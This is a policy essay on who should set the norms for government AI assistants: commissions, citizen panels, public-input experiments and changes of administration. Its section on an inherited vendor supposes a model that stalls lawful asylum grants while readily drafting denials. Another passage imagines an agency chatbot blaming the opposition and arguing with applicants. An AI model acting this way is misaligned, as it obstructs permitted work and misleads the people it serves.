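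A council like this for government AI would give some minorities a vote on the norms, which the Sentencing Commission's party limit does not do. It works best for people who already have an organization. Muslims have associations that can nominate a member, but people whom a program has wrongly listed as likely fraudsters usually don't know about one another. If the council had binding powers, a church or a union could nominate members but not appoint them, because the US Constitution generally requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority.

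### Whether a president can fire the commissioners

Eleven days before Frazier and Reddie published their proposal, the Supreme Court made it much harder to protect officials from being removed without cause. Their article does not mention the ruling.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and that Congress had relied on to create dozens of independent agencies.

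Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power for him. He held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. So if a commission sets binding rules for AI vendors, Congress can no longer protect its members from dismissal. The same is probably true of a commission that binds only federal agencies, because it would be giving orders to the president's subordinates.

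An advisory commission has a better chance. Roberts accepted that a body with no executive power need not be subject to removal at will, and that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". But CAISI looks like the wrong place for one because it is part of the Commerce Department. A commission there would help the executive branch choose its own tools, so a court might well decide that it falls under the president's control. The Sentencing Commission belongs to the judicial branch, but the Court allowed that in *Mistretta* because sentencing is the judges' own subject, and advice on welfare benefits is not. It would be safer to place the commission alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The commission could then publish scores for legislators and the public without telling any agency what to buy.

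The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the bank's governors by 5 votes to 4 (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). Roberts relied on the Founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow. The Court has tied this exception to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI commission has no comparable predecessor from that period.

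The limit on members from one party and the six-year terms protect the commission much less if the president can fire members at will. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that a president can get around a party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, as Trump had done at the FTC. A president can also cut short a six-year term by firing the member.

The tools that remain include Senate approval of nominees, quorums and supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If an AI commission had seven members and needed five votes to change a norm, the four from the president's party could not change one alone, even if the president fired the other three. The five-vote requirement would substitute for job security, but it would only protect existing norms. A bad norm would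 be just as hard to correct, and a president who disliked the commission could stop it from changing any norms by firing three members.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effect. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought presidents could not control those agencies, but the ruling lets presidents control them. Congress should therefore give a new AI commission only the binding powers it would be willing to give the president directly.

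### Which norms an unelected body should write

The legal problem is American. Other countries can still protect their commissioners, but they would have to decide which choices to leave to them. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should insulate a body from politics only if they can give it a clear goal, the public's preferences are reasonably settled, and the body won't have to make large choices about who gains and loses or about a society's values.

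Tucker also wants a reason to think that politicians would not stick to the goal themselves. The need for expertise isn't enough, because experts can advise a minister in public and leave the decision to her. His model case is interest rates. The British government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the rate, because a government facing an election is tempted to make borrowing cheap and deal with the inflation later.

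The benefits assistant's norms do not all pass.

| Norm for the assistant | Clear goal? | Settled preferences? | Large choice about who gains and loses? | Suitable for a commission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the current rules correctly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell applicants when it can't answer | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Answer dialect speakers as accurately as others | Yes, once somebody sets the permitted gap | In principle | Yes, if closing the gap is expensive | Only the tests |
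| Advise applicants to report income when the rule is unclear | No, because saving money conflicts with paying people what they are owed | No | Yes | No |
| Use postcodes to list likely fraudsters | Partly | No | Yes, poor districts face more investigations | No |
| Say whether abortion is wrong | No | No | It is a choice about values | No |

Even accuracy involves some judgment. Gorsuch observed that policymaking by experts almost always requires trade-offs between competing values. Suppose one assistant answers 95 of every 100 questions and gets six wrong, while another answers 80 and gets two wrong. Applicants who face a wait of weeks for a caseworker might prefer the first, while those who could lose their home over a mistake might prefer the second. A legislature could set maximum error and refusal rates and leave the commission to work out how to measure them. China's chatbot standard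 already sets a maximum refusal rate.

The political questions are harder for Tucker's approach. Insulation would help most with questions like whether the benefits policy is fair, because the risk of partisan capture is greatest there. But the public also disagrees most about how to answer these questions well, so an unelected commission has the weakest claim to write the answers.

Dividing the job between the legislature and the commission would solve much of this problem. The legislature could require the assistant to give the main objections along with the government's reasons, and a government would need an open vote to weaken that rule. The commission would test whether the assistant complies and publish the results. It would still decide which objections count as the main ones, but it would have far less power over the content than if it had also chosen the rule.

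Some unelected bodies that would fail the tests have lasted for decades, so a defender of independent commissions could argue that the tests are too strict. The Sentencing Commission decides how many years of prison a crime deserves, and German broadcasting councils decide what counts as balanced television. But neither depends on insulation alone. Congress can block a new guideline before it takes effect, judges can depart from one in a particular case, and the German councils include many of the groups that care about the programs. The record of these two bodies suggests that an unelected body may handle questions of value if other people can overrule it or if those affected have seats on it, but it gives little support to a commission of seven experts with the final say on abortion.

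### A separate branch of government

Some scholars want to take the supervision of AI out of the executive altogether. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Gil, 2022) proposes a fourth branch of government to make sure that algorithms respect constitutional principles. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) borrows the idea of a "control" power from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, who wanted a separate branch to watch over officials.

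Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets three minimum conditions for a state's use of AI. Citizens must know which systems the state uses, perhaps through a public register like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam. Valid laws must govern those systems, and voters must be able to influence the laws through fair elections. An authority independent of the executive must supervise the systems. He argues that elections are not enough because both parties in a two-party system might tolerate illegal surveillance of the same minority, leaving its members with no real choice even if they could vote freely.

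This is a good argument for an independent supervisor, supported by the unopposed SyRI law, but a weaker one for an independent author. Under his conditions, the rules still come from laws that voters can influence, and the control authority checks whether officials follow those rules. If the authority also wrote the rules, it would be judging its own work. In the United States, a branch outside the president's control with power to enforce the law would need a constitutional amendment, since Roberts rejected a "headless fourth branch".

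Taiwan has tried Sun's idea of a separate branch to watch officials. Its constitution gives a Control Yuan the power to investigate officials, censure them and audit public spending. The president nominates its members and the legislature must approve them. In early 2005 the opposition controlled the legislature and refused to vote on the president's nominees, so the Control Yuan had no members for more than three years, until the summer of 2008.

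## Citizens as authors: panels, surveys and public charters

A panel of citizens drawn by lot needs no nominations, so politicians can't leave it empty as they did Taiwan's Control Yuan. They can't easily pack it either, because every round draws new people. Frazier and Reddie rely on this in public reasoning fidelity, their method for choosing government models. Their proposed commission would organize the panels, but the citizens' judgments would be the standard for the models.

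### Scoring a model against a panel

Each panel would mirror the people concerned, so a panel for immigration cases would reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. The panel and the models would judge the same hypothetical cases, and a model would score well if its verdicts and reasons were close to the panel's. A model that reached the panel's verdict for reasons the panel rejects would get a lower score, because the reasons officials give affect how they decide later cases.

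Frazier and Reddie give no formula, and the choice of formula matters a lot when a panel is divided. Suppose 100 citizens consider the applicant whose brother sleeps on her sofa and earns $1,000 a month. Fifty-two would count all of his income as household income, because people who live together share costs. The other 48 would count none of it, because a guest can leave at any time. Four models answer the same case.

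| Model's answer | Point for the majority's verdict | Point for the majority's reason | Members who chose the same amount | Distance from the panel's average of $520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count $1,000, because people who live together share costs | 1 | 1 | 52 | $480 |
| Count $1,000, because the office needs to save money | 1 | 0 | 52 | $480 |
| Count nothing, because he is a guest | 0 | 0 | 48 | $520 |
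| Count $520, as a compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

If the score follows the majority, the first model gets full marks and the third gets none, although nearly half the panel agreed with the third. A new panel could also reverse the result. If the population were split 52 to 48, a new panel of 100 would produce the opposite majority about three times in ten. Scoring by distance from the average makes the result depend less on who is on the panel, but then the compromise wins with an amount that nobody on the panel proposed. The commission could instead run each case many times and compare the proportion of each answer with the panel's. A model that counted the brother's pay in 52% of its runs would then match the panel perfectly, but it would treat identical applicants differently by chance.

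On issues like abortion and firearms, where opinion divides by party, Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model presents the competing arguments fairly. That would work for the voter who asks whether the benefits policy is fair, but not for the applicant, because the office has to decide how much of her brother's pay to count. On a case this close, the most useful thing a panel can report may be that the public is divided and somebody else has to choose.

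### Mistakes, test preparation and technical subjects

One objection Frazier and Reddie raise to their own method is that a model loses points for reaching a better answer than the panel's. They reply that the score is advisory and mainly makes such differences visible, but this reply is weaker if high scores also win contracts.

Vendors would also train their models to do well. Sealed cases stop the models from memorizing the answers, but a vendor could run its own citizen panels and train on those. Its model would then get better at predicting public opinion, which is roughly what the method rewards, but might get worse at telling officials when the public is wrong. Frazier and Reddie also worry about a loop. If officials absorb their model's way of reasoning, and the commission picks the model that reasons most like the public, policy proposals could become too similar. They say the process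 must avoid this but don't explain how.

Technical subjects are less of an obstacle than they seem. Few citizens have useful intuitions about how much capital a regional bank should hold, but the commission's committees would brief them first. Frazier and Reddie cite citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ireland as precedents. The 160 members of the British Columbia assembly spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems before they recommended a new one. Benefit rules are no harder to understand than electoral systems, but the assembly took almost a year to answer a single question, and a benefits assistant needs hundreds of norms.

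### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

AI companies have tried quicker ways of getting norms from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants were meant to mirror US adults by age, gender, income and region, but the organizers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

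Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127. After the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 remained.

Software then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two groups. A statement that 90% of each group approved scored 0.81. One that 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller approved scored only 0.45, even though about three-quarters of all participants approved it. The cutoff was 0.723, which gave the public text as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own. This process was much stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as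 Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule.

The public text shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity, and on answers that are easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's more often listed bad behavior.

Anthropic trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and math tests. On a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public text was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, calls this difference "clear but small". None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its text.

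A political test, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of various groups of Americans, had a more surprising result. The model with the public text resembled every political group less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often because the public's rules stressed impartiality. This result is awkward for public reasoning fidelity because it suggests that people may not want an AI to reason as they would themselves.

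The consensus rule also left out the hardest choices. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the public text, so such conflicts were left to the model. In a benefits assistant's work, they arise every day, whenever protecting public money makes it harder for someone to claim what she is owed.

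### OpenAI's surveys

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge specific answers instead of general rules. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's specification, and it agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is rough because it depends on how that particular model interpreted a vague text.

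Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One reason for caution was that participants had judged each answer by itself, without considering what would happen if millions of people could get, for example, targeted political persuasion. The concern is sensible, but the company didn't ask the participants about it or check the final proposals with them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to change higher-ranked rules, so the public has the least influence over the highest-ranked ones, which a government customer can't override either.

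*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to scoring models on the public's reasons. It used criteria for good answers that participants had rated or written themselves. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted an answer to give evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, without hinting that poor people are lazy.

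The researchers scored new answers by these criteria and had 982 people rank the answers. For pairs of answers, the scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but with an individual's ranking only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the gap probably comes from disagreement among individuals, so a model can fit the combined ranking fairly well and still disappoint many of the people who contributed to it.

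### The Swiss charter

Apertus, the open model from Swiss public universities, has a charter of 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, respecting people's choices and keeping humans in control. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, the developers tested the charter on 163 residents recruited through an online survey platform and a university laboratory. Respondents read each article and said how far a chatbot should follow it. About 88% of them passed an attention check.

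Average agreement was 97.3% excluding neutral answers and about 91% including them. The least popular article, which requires the model to respect the boundaries of licensed professions, got 92.6%. The survey shows that hardly any respondents objected to the charter. The developers go too far in concluding that it captures shared Swiss values, because respondents could only rate a finished text, and people in most countries would probably agree that AI should prevent harm.

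It gives less information about what they would want when two articles conflict. Respondents ranked the article on resolving value conflicts relatively low in importance. An office would need that article most, because people who all agree that an assistant should be honest and fair can still split 52 to 48 over the case of the brother.

For controversial issues, the developers had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, then used the ratings to train Apertus. They therefore relied on a foreign company's model to interpret the Swiss charter. This may have done no harm, but the way some Chinese models handle political questions is a reason to check.

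The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to wider participation. Citizens can draft text as well as approve it. In a report on EPFL's website, the 40 members of a citizens' assembly on AI presented 20 proposals they had drafted and approved themselves.

### Whether the public's answer binds anyone

Two McGill University researchers, writing in Stuff, call consultation without power "participation-washing". They argue that organizers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the agenda, the data and the decision. They write, "Input that can be overruled is not governance." They want an independent regulator that can say no to AI companies and that enforces moral standards set by ordinary people.

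The charge fits both companies' projects fairly well. When Anthropic published its results, Claude still ran on the text the company's employees had written, and OpenAI's reviewers made the final decision on every proposal. But advice can matter even when officials are free to ignore it, as some of the changes to GSA's purchasing clause suggest. Both companies also published their data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the companies did. A benefits office could go further and publish its reasons whenever it did not follow a panel's verdict.

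Making the verdict binding would give power to a hundred people chosen by lot, who have no mandate from everyone else and whom voters can't remove for writing a bad norm. Ireland dealt with this problem by holding a referendum. A citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that parliament should be able to legalize abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed the next year. In British Columbia, almost 58% voted for the assembly's electoral system in 2005, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed. Nobody would hold a referendum on a chatbot's household-income rule, but a legislature could promise to vote on a panel's proposals by a fixed date.

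Citizen authorship does well on input legitimacy, and a panel chosen by lottery is hard to capture. But whoever writes the questions keeps a lot of power. Anthropic and its partner decided which statements were irrelevant, OpenAI selected the prompts, and the Apertus developers wrote the articles. A panel would still need expert help after the vote to get its norms into a model. Anthropic reports that its team might not have managed to train a model on the public text without close help from the people who invented the training method.

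People can also decline to serve. The University of Zurich reports that more men than women registered for one Swiss citizens' assembly, an imbalance that a second draw corrected. People with only compulsory schooling were much harder to recruit. A benefits panel would particularly need them, since many applicants are likely to have the same level of education.

### One member in twenty

Suppose one resident in twenty speaks too little of the national language to use the benefits assistant easily. If the office draws a panel of 20 purely by lot, there is a 36% chance that the panel will include none of these residents. A quota can guarantee one of them a seat, but she can still lose 19 to 1 on whether the assistant should answer in her language. A score based on the majority's verdict would then give full marks to a model that agreed with the majority and none to a model that agreed with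 her.

Her best chance is to persuade them. Someone who describes losing a month's rent because she misunderstood a letter might well change a few votes, but only if the panel's members talk to one another. Anthropic's participants only wrote statements and voted on them, and OpenAI's each ranked the answers alone.

Anthropic's consensus rule would not have protected her either, because the software found only two opinion groups. If one-twentieth of the participants, about 50 people, were all in the smaller group and rejected a statement that everyone else approved, the statement would still have scored about 0.86 and gone into the text. Summaries can make this worse. Hitzig and colleagues reduced each prompt's criteria to at most four compatible ones, and say that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

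Majorities do sometimes look after other people. The rule about people with disabilities passed easily, probably because almost nobody opposes it and anyone can imagine needing it. But the organizers' own suggestion that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities didn't make it into the final text. A panel can therefore reasonably decide how bluntly the assistant should warn applicants about mistakes, but a statute or a court should settle whether nationality may count toward putting someone on the fraud list before the panel meets.

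## The change of US administration in 2025: what survives an election

A later government may want to undo a norm, whoever wrote it. When Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, he inherited rules for federal AI that were less than a year old, and he kept more of them than his rhetoric suggested.

### From the Blueprint to the April 2025 memo

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* appeared in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT. It set out five nonbinding principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect privacy. People should know when a system affects them and why, and should be able to turn to a human instead.

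Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 led to binding rules for federal agencies. The president's budget office (OMB) published a draft two days later and received 208 written comments in about a month, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters worried that officials could waive the safeguards too freely, so OMB required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. OMB issued the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on March 28. Agencies had until December 1 to adopt its safeguards for sensitive uses or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

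Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) give a sympathetic account of this approach in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*. (Mulligan was a senior White House technology official in 2023 and 2024.) They think its best idea was to assess each use of AI rather than the model alone. A model that is harmless when it summarizes letters may be dangerous when it helps decide whose benefits to stop.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out, so OMB's memo stayed in effect for another 73 days. A new order on January 23 directed OMB to revise the memo, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through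 Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on April 3, apparently without a public draft. An official quoted in the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025) blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

| | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits | No such duty |
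| Vanished | Let people choose a human instead, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, where possible |
| Narrowed | Test for significant gaps in performance between demographic groups, and reduce those that harm "equity" | Document effects on civil rights, and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Narrowed | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
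| Renamed | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Stayed | Impact assessments, testing, independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals | The same, with less detail |
| Stayed | Chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses, compliance plans | The same |
| New | | An exemption for small pilots; an official must sign to accept the risk |

More of the duties survived the change of administration than were dropped. Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, and an expert quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* saw more overlap than he had expected. But most of the dropped duties were ones that an applicant would have noticed. If a federal benefits office's AI wrongly flags her as a fraudster, she can still appeal the resulting decision, but the office no longer has to tell her that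 AI was involved, so she may not know what to challenge.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, also thinks the new memo made waivers easier to get, but both memos word the test identically. The new deadline probably mattered more, because it gave agencies another 365 days to document their safeguards, only four months after the old deadline had passed. A rule's survival on paper is also weak evidence that agencies follow it. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required.

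Statutes explain part of what survived. A law that Trump signed in December 2020 required OMB to issue such a memo and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A law that Biden signed in 2022 requires agencies to list their AI uses. The new memo also ties its language on unlawful discrimination to the 2020 law, but it drops the word "equity," whose definition OMB had taken from one of Biden's orders.

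The chief AI officers survived for a different reason, which is that Trump's administration found them useful. Their government-wide role came from the order he revoked, but his administration recast them as "change agents and AI advocates", as MeriTalk reports. Biden had likewise left in place Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy federal AI, which he could have revoked with a signature. Mulligan and Bamberger call the Biden approach durable. That is a strong claim about a memo that lasted a year, but its focus on uses remains.

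### What it takes to change a norm

Some candidate authors, or their successors, can change a norm far more easily than others. The times below are rough and come mostly from the cases in earlier sections.

| Author | What it takes | How long | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | A signature | A day to revoke an order; months to replace the rules under it | Courts, if the president lacks the authority |
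| Agency, by memo or deviation | An official's decision | Weeks to months; 227 days for GSA's clause | The president; courts |
| Agency, by full rulemaking | A draft, a comment period, and a final rule with reasons | Often more than a year | The president; courts; Congress, by passing a law |
| Congress | A vote in both chambers and the president's signature | Months to years | Either chamber; usually 41 senators; the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override |
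| Independent commission | A vote, such as four of seven members | About a year; over three years if seats stay empty | A minority of members; Congress |
| Courts | A lawsuit and a ruling | Five or six years after the law passed, in Hesse and the SyRI case | A higher court |
| Citizens' panel | A verdict that somebody with power adopts | Up to a year for the panel alone | Whoever has to adopt it |
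| Developer | A company decision | Days for instructions or filters, longer for training | Nobody in government, unless a law or contract allows it |

An election changes the first two rows almost immediately. It takes longer to change a full regulation, such as the health department's 2024 rule that hospitals and insurers must take reasonable steps against discrimination by their AI tools. An election doesn't change the developer's norms, though the company can change them in days.

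### The case for letting norms change, and its limits

Voters should be able to change what a government's AI does. If they elect a president who promised to pay doubtful benefit claims first and check them later, the benefits assistant should stop telling applicants to report a brother's income just to be safe. A norm that blocked this change would keep the assistant consistent but override the voters' choice.

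But applicants would find it hard to trust an assistant whose values change with each election, because they would reasonably suspect that its answers depend on who won rather than on the law. This is a plausible guess, because the experiments on trust in government AI described earlier didn't vary who had changed the AI's norms or when.

The danger is greater during the campaign, when an incumbent controls the assistant and the challenger does not. The Department of Education set a precedent with much simpler software during the government shutdown of October 2025, when it changed furloughed employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators. A federal judge ruled that this violated the employees' freedom of speech. An assistant has no freedom of speech, so that ruling would not stop an agency from having its chatbot blame the opposition whenever an applicant asks why her payment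 is late and, unlike an automatic email, argue with her if she disagrees.

### A president who inherits the wrong vendor

Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 whose AI vendor won't support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. This president has the opposite problem, because the old norms are too hard to change. The scenario is fairly realistic because, as Rozenshtein notes, xAI's Grok already runs on classified Pentagon networks and at a national laboratory.

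Suppose the vendor's model drafts asylum denials readily but stalls when an officer wants to grant a claim. The new president can revoke Trump's order on ideological neutrality on her first day, but that would not change the model. Her officials can rewrite its standing instructions, but this may not overcome its training. If the contract includes GSA's clause, they can suspend the model at any time. If it includes Hegseth's "any lawful use" language, that would now help her, because the vendor could not cite its own policy as a reason to refuse. Replacing the model would still take months, and until then asylum officers would have to do without it or find ways around its resistance.

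Rozenshtein is clearly right that an incoming official should be able to drop the vendor. Otherwise a private company's norms would stay in place after voters had rejected them, with even less claim to survive the election than an old statute has. She may insist that the model draft lawful grants as competently as lawful denials, but that doesn't entitle her to an assistant that tells applicants how cruel her predecessor was.

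### The case against entrenchment

One response to this turnover is to entrench good norms so that no single election can remove them. Thomas Jefferson made the classic objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that no generation had the right to bind the next and proposing that every law lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that expiring laws would leave people unable to plan, and that the living benefit from what the dead have built.

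Jefferson's objection is stronger for AI, because 19 years is a very long time in this field. The 2024 memo gave applicants the right to choose a human over the software, which protects them while officials are better at the job. If Biden had entrenched the memo, every office would have to keep a second process running even if the software became faster and fairer. OMB seems to have foreseen this, since it let agencies waive the right where the human alternative would be less fair.

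People who favor entrenchment tend to imagine entrenching their own side's norms. If Trump had entrenched the July 2025 order, the president elected in 2028 would be stuck with a neutrality rule that names DEI as its example of a dogma. The power to entrench also makes capture more valuable, since a party that holds office for one term could write norms for several. Mulligan and Bamberger similarly warn against "baking" values into technology at any one moment, because such decisions are hard to reverse. They prefer designs that leave room for different choices in different settings.

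Still, the objection doesn't apply equally to every norm. A rule that a government's assistant may not campaign, and must give every voter the correct registration deadline, helps ensure that a later majority can form and correct earlier mistakes. Ely's argument for judges who keep the channels of political change open supports entrenching a short list of such rules, but not the household-income norm.

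### Polish public television

Poland has gone through two sharp changes of control over a publicly funded source of information. The Law and Justice party won the October 2015 parliamentary election. By the end of December, parliament had passed a law that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' managers and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, took over the television company TVP in January 2016. That summer the party gave the power to appoint managers to a new National Media Council, whose members serve six-year terms. The Constitutional Tribunal held in December 2016 that the first law had unconstitutionally bypassed the existing broadcasting regulator, but the new council stayed. International observers found that TVP had acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election.

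Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland on December 13, 2023. Its opponents still controlled the council, and President Andrzej Duda, their ally, could veto any new law. Within a week the culture minister used the state's rights as a shareholder to dismiss the managers of the public broadcaster, TVP, and its news channel went off the air. After Duda vetoed funding for public media, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let them keep broadcasting under people he had appointed. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticized TVP under the previous government, doubted that his method was lawful.

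Law and Justice had entrenched its people, which failed to preserve its norms and gave the next government a reason to go around the law. It may also have given the government after that a precedent. An AI commission full of one party's appointees could provoke the same reaction.

The comparison has limits. Poles who disliked the new TVP could watch another channel, and many moved to the right-wing TV Republika, while a benefits applicant has only one office to ask. Everyone in Poland could also see the takeover happen. A government can rewrite an assistant's instructions without occupying a building or replacing presenters, and the public might notice nothing for months. On the other hand, the American government buys its models from several private companies, so it has no single director to dismiss. The revisions of April 2025 were also much milder than either Polish overhaul.

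### Sunsets, delays and cross-party votes

Several mechanisms make a norm harder to change on impulse without locking it in. One is a sunset clause, under which the norm expires unless somebody renews it. The ideological neutrality memo has a two-year limit, but it expires within the same presidency, so no other party gets a say in whether to renew it.

Experience with longer sunsets is mixed. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on the Patriot Act's power to collect business records, then extended it repeatedly. It narrowed the power only in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk, and let it lapse in 2020 when the two chambers couldn't agree. The deadlines gave critics a chance to bargain, but the critics needed the leak too. Sunsets also suit permissions better than protections. If a ban on using nationality expires, the people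 on the list lose their protection, whereas an office whose permission for a fraud-detection system expires must stop using it.

A second device is to delay a change until after the next election, when the people who made it may no longer be in power. The Twenty-seventh Amendment does this for congressional pay. That pay has not risen since 2009, but mainly because members keep voting to block automatic increases, so the amendment is weak evidence that delay restrains anyone. Delay also makes it easy for a successor to cancel the change, which would be useful if a norm favored the incumbent. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule for AI chips and model weights that gave companies until May to comply, and the Trump administration dropped it in May.

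Freezing an assistant's answers to political questions for a short period before each election seems more practical than waiting up to four years to correct a bad answer. Federal law already bars states from systematically purging their voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. In October 2024 a judge used this rule to stop a purge in Alabama, but the Supreme Court let a similar one in Virginia continue. A freeze on an assistant's answers would need an exception for factual errors, which officials would be tempted to stretch.

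The best American evidence is for cross-party approval, though the sample is tiny. The AI duties that both parties voted into law in 2020 and 2022 survived the change of administration in 2025. But when parties can't agree, a cross-party requirement can lead to deadlock or be weakened, as happened in Spain. A 2006 law required two-thirds of parliament to approve the board of Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE. In 2012 a conservative government lowered the threshold by decree. Parliament restored it in 2017 and then deadlocked, so a provisional administrator ran RTVE from 2018 to 2021. In 2024 a left-wing government lowered the threshold again.

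Deadlock should do less damage to an assistant than to a broadcaster, because the assistant can keep following the last norm that both sides accepted. That gives an advantage to whoever wrote the first norm, so the opposition needs a vote on the original text as well as on later changes. The voting threshold also needs protection, because in Spain two governments that couldn't get the required two-thirds of the votes changed the requirement.
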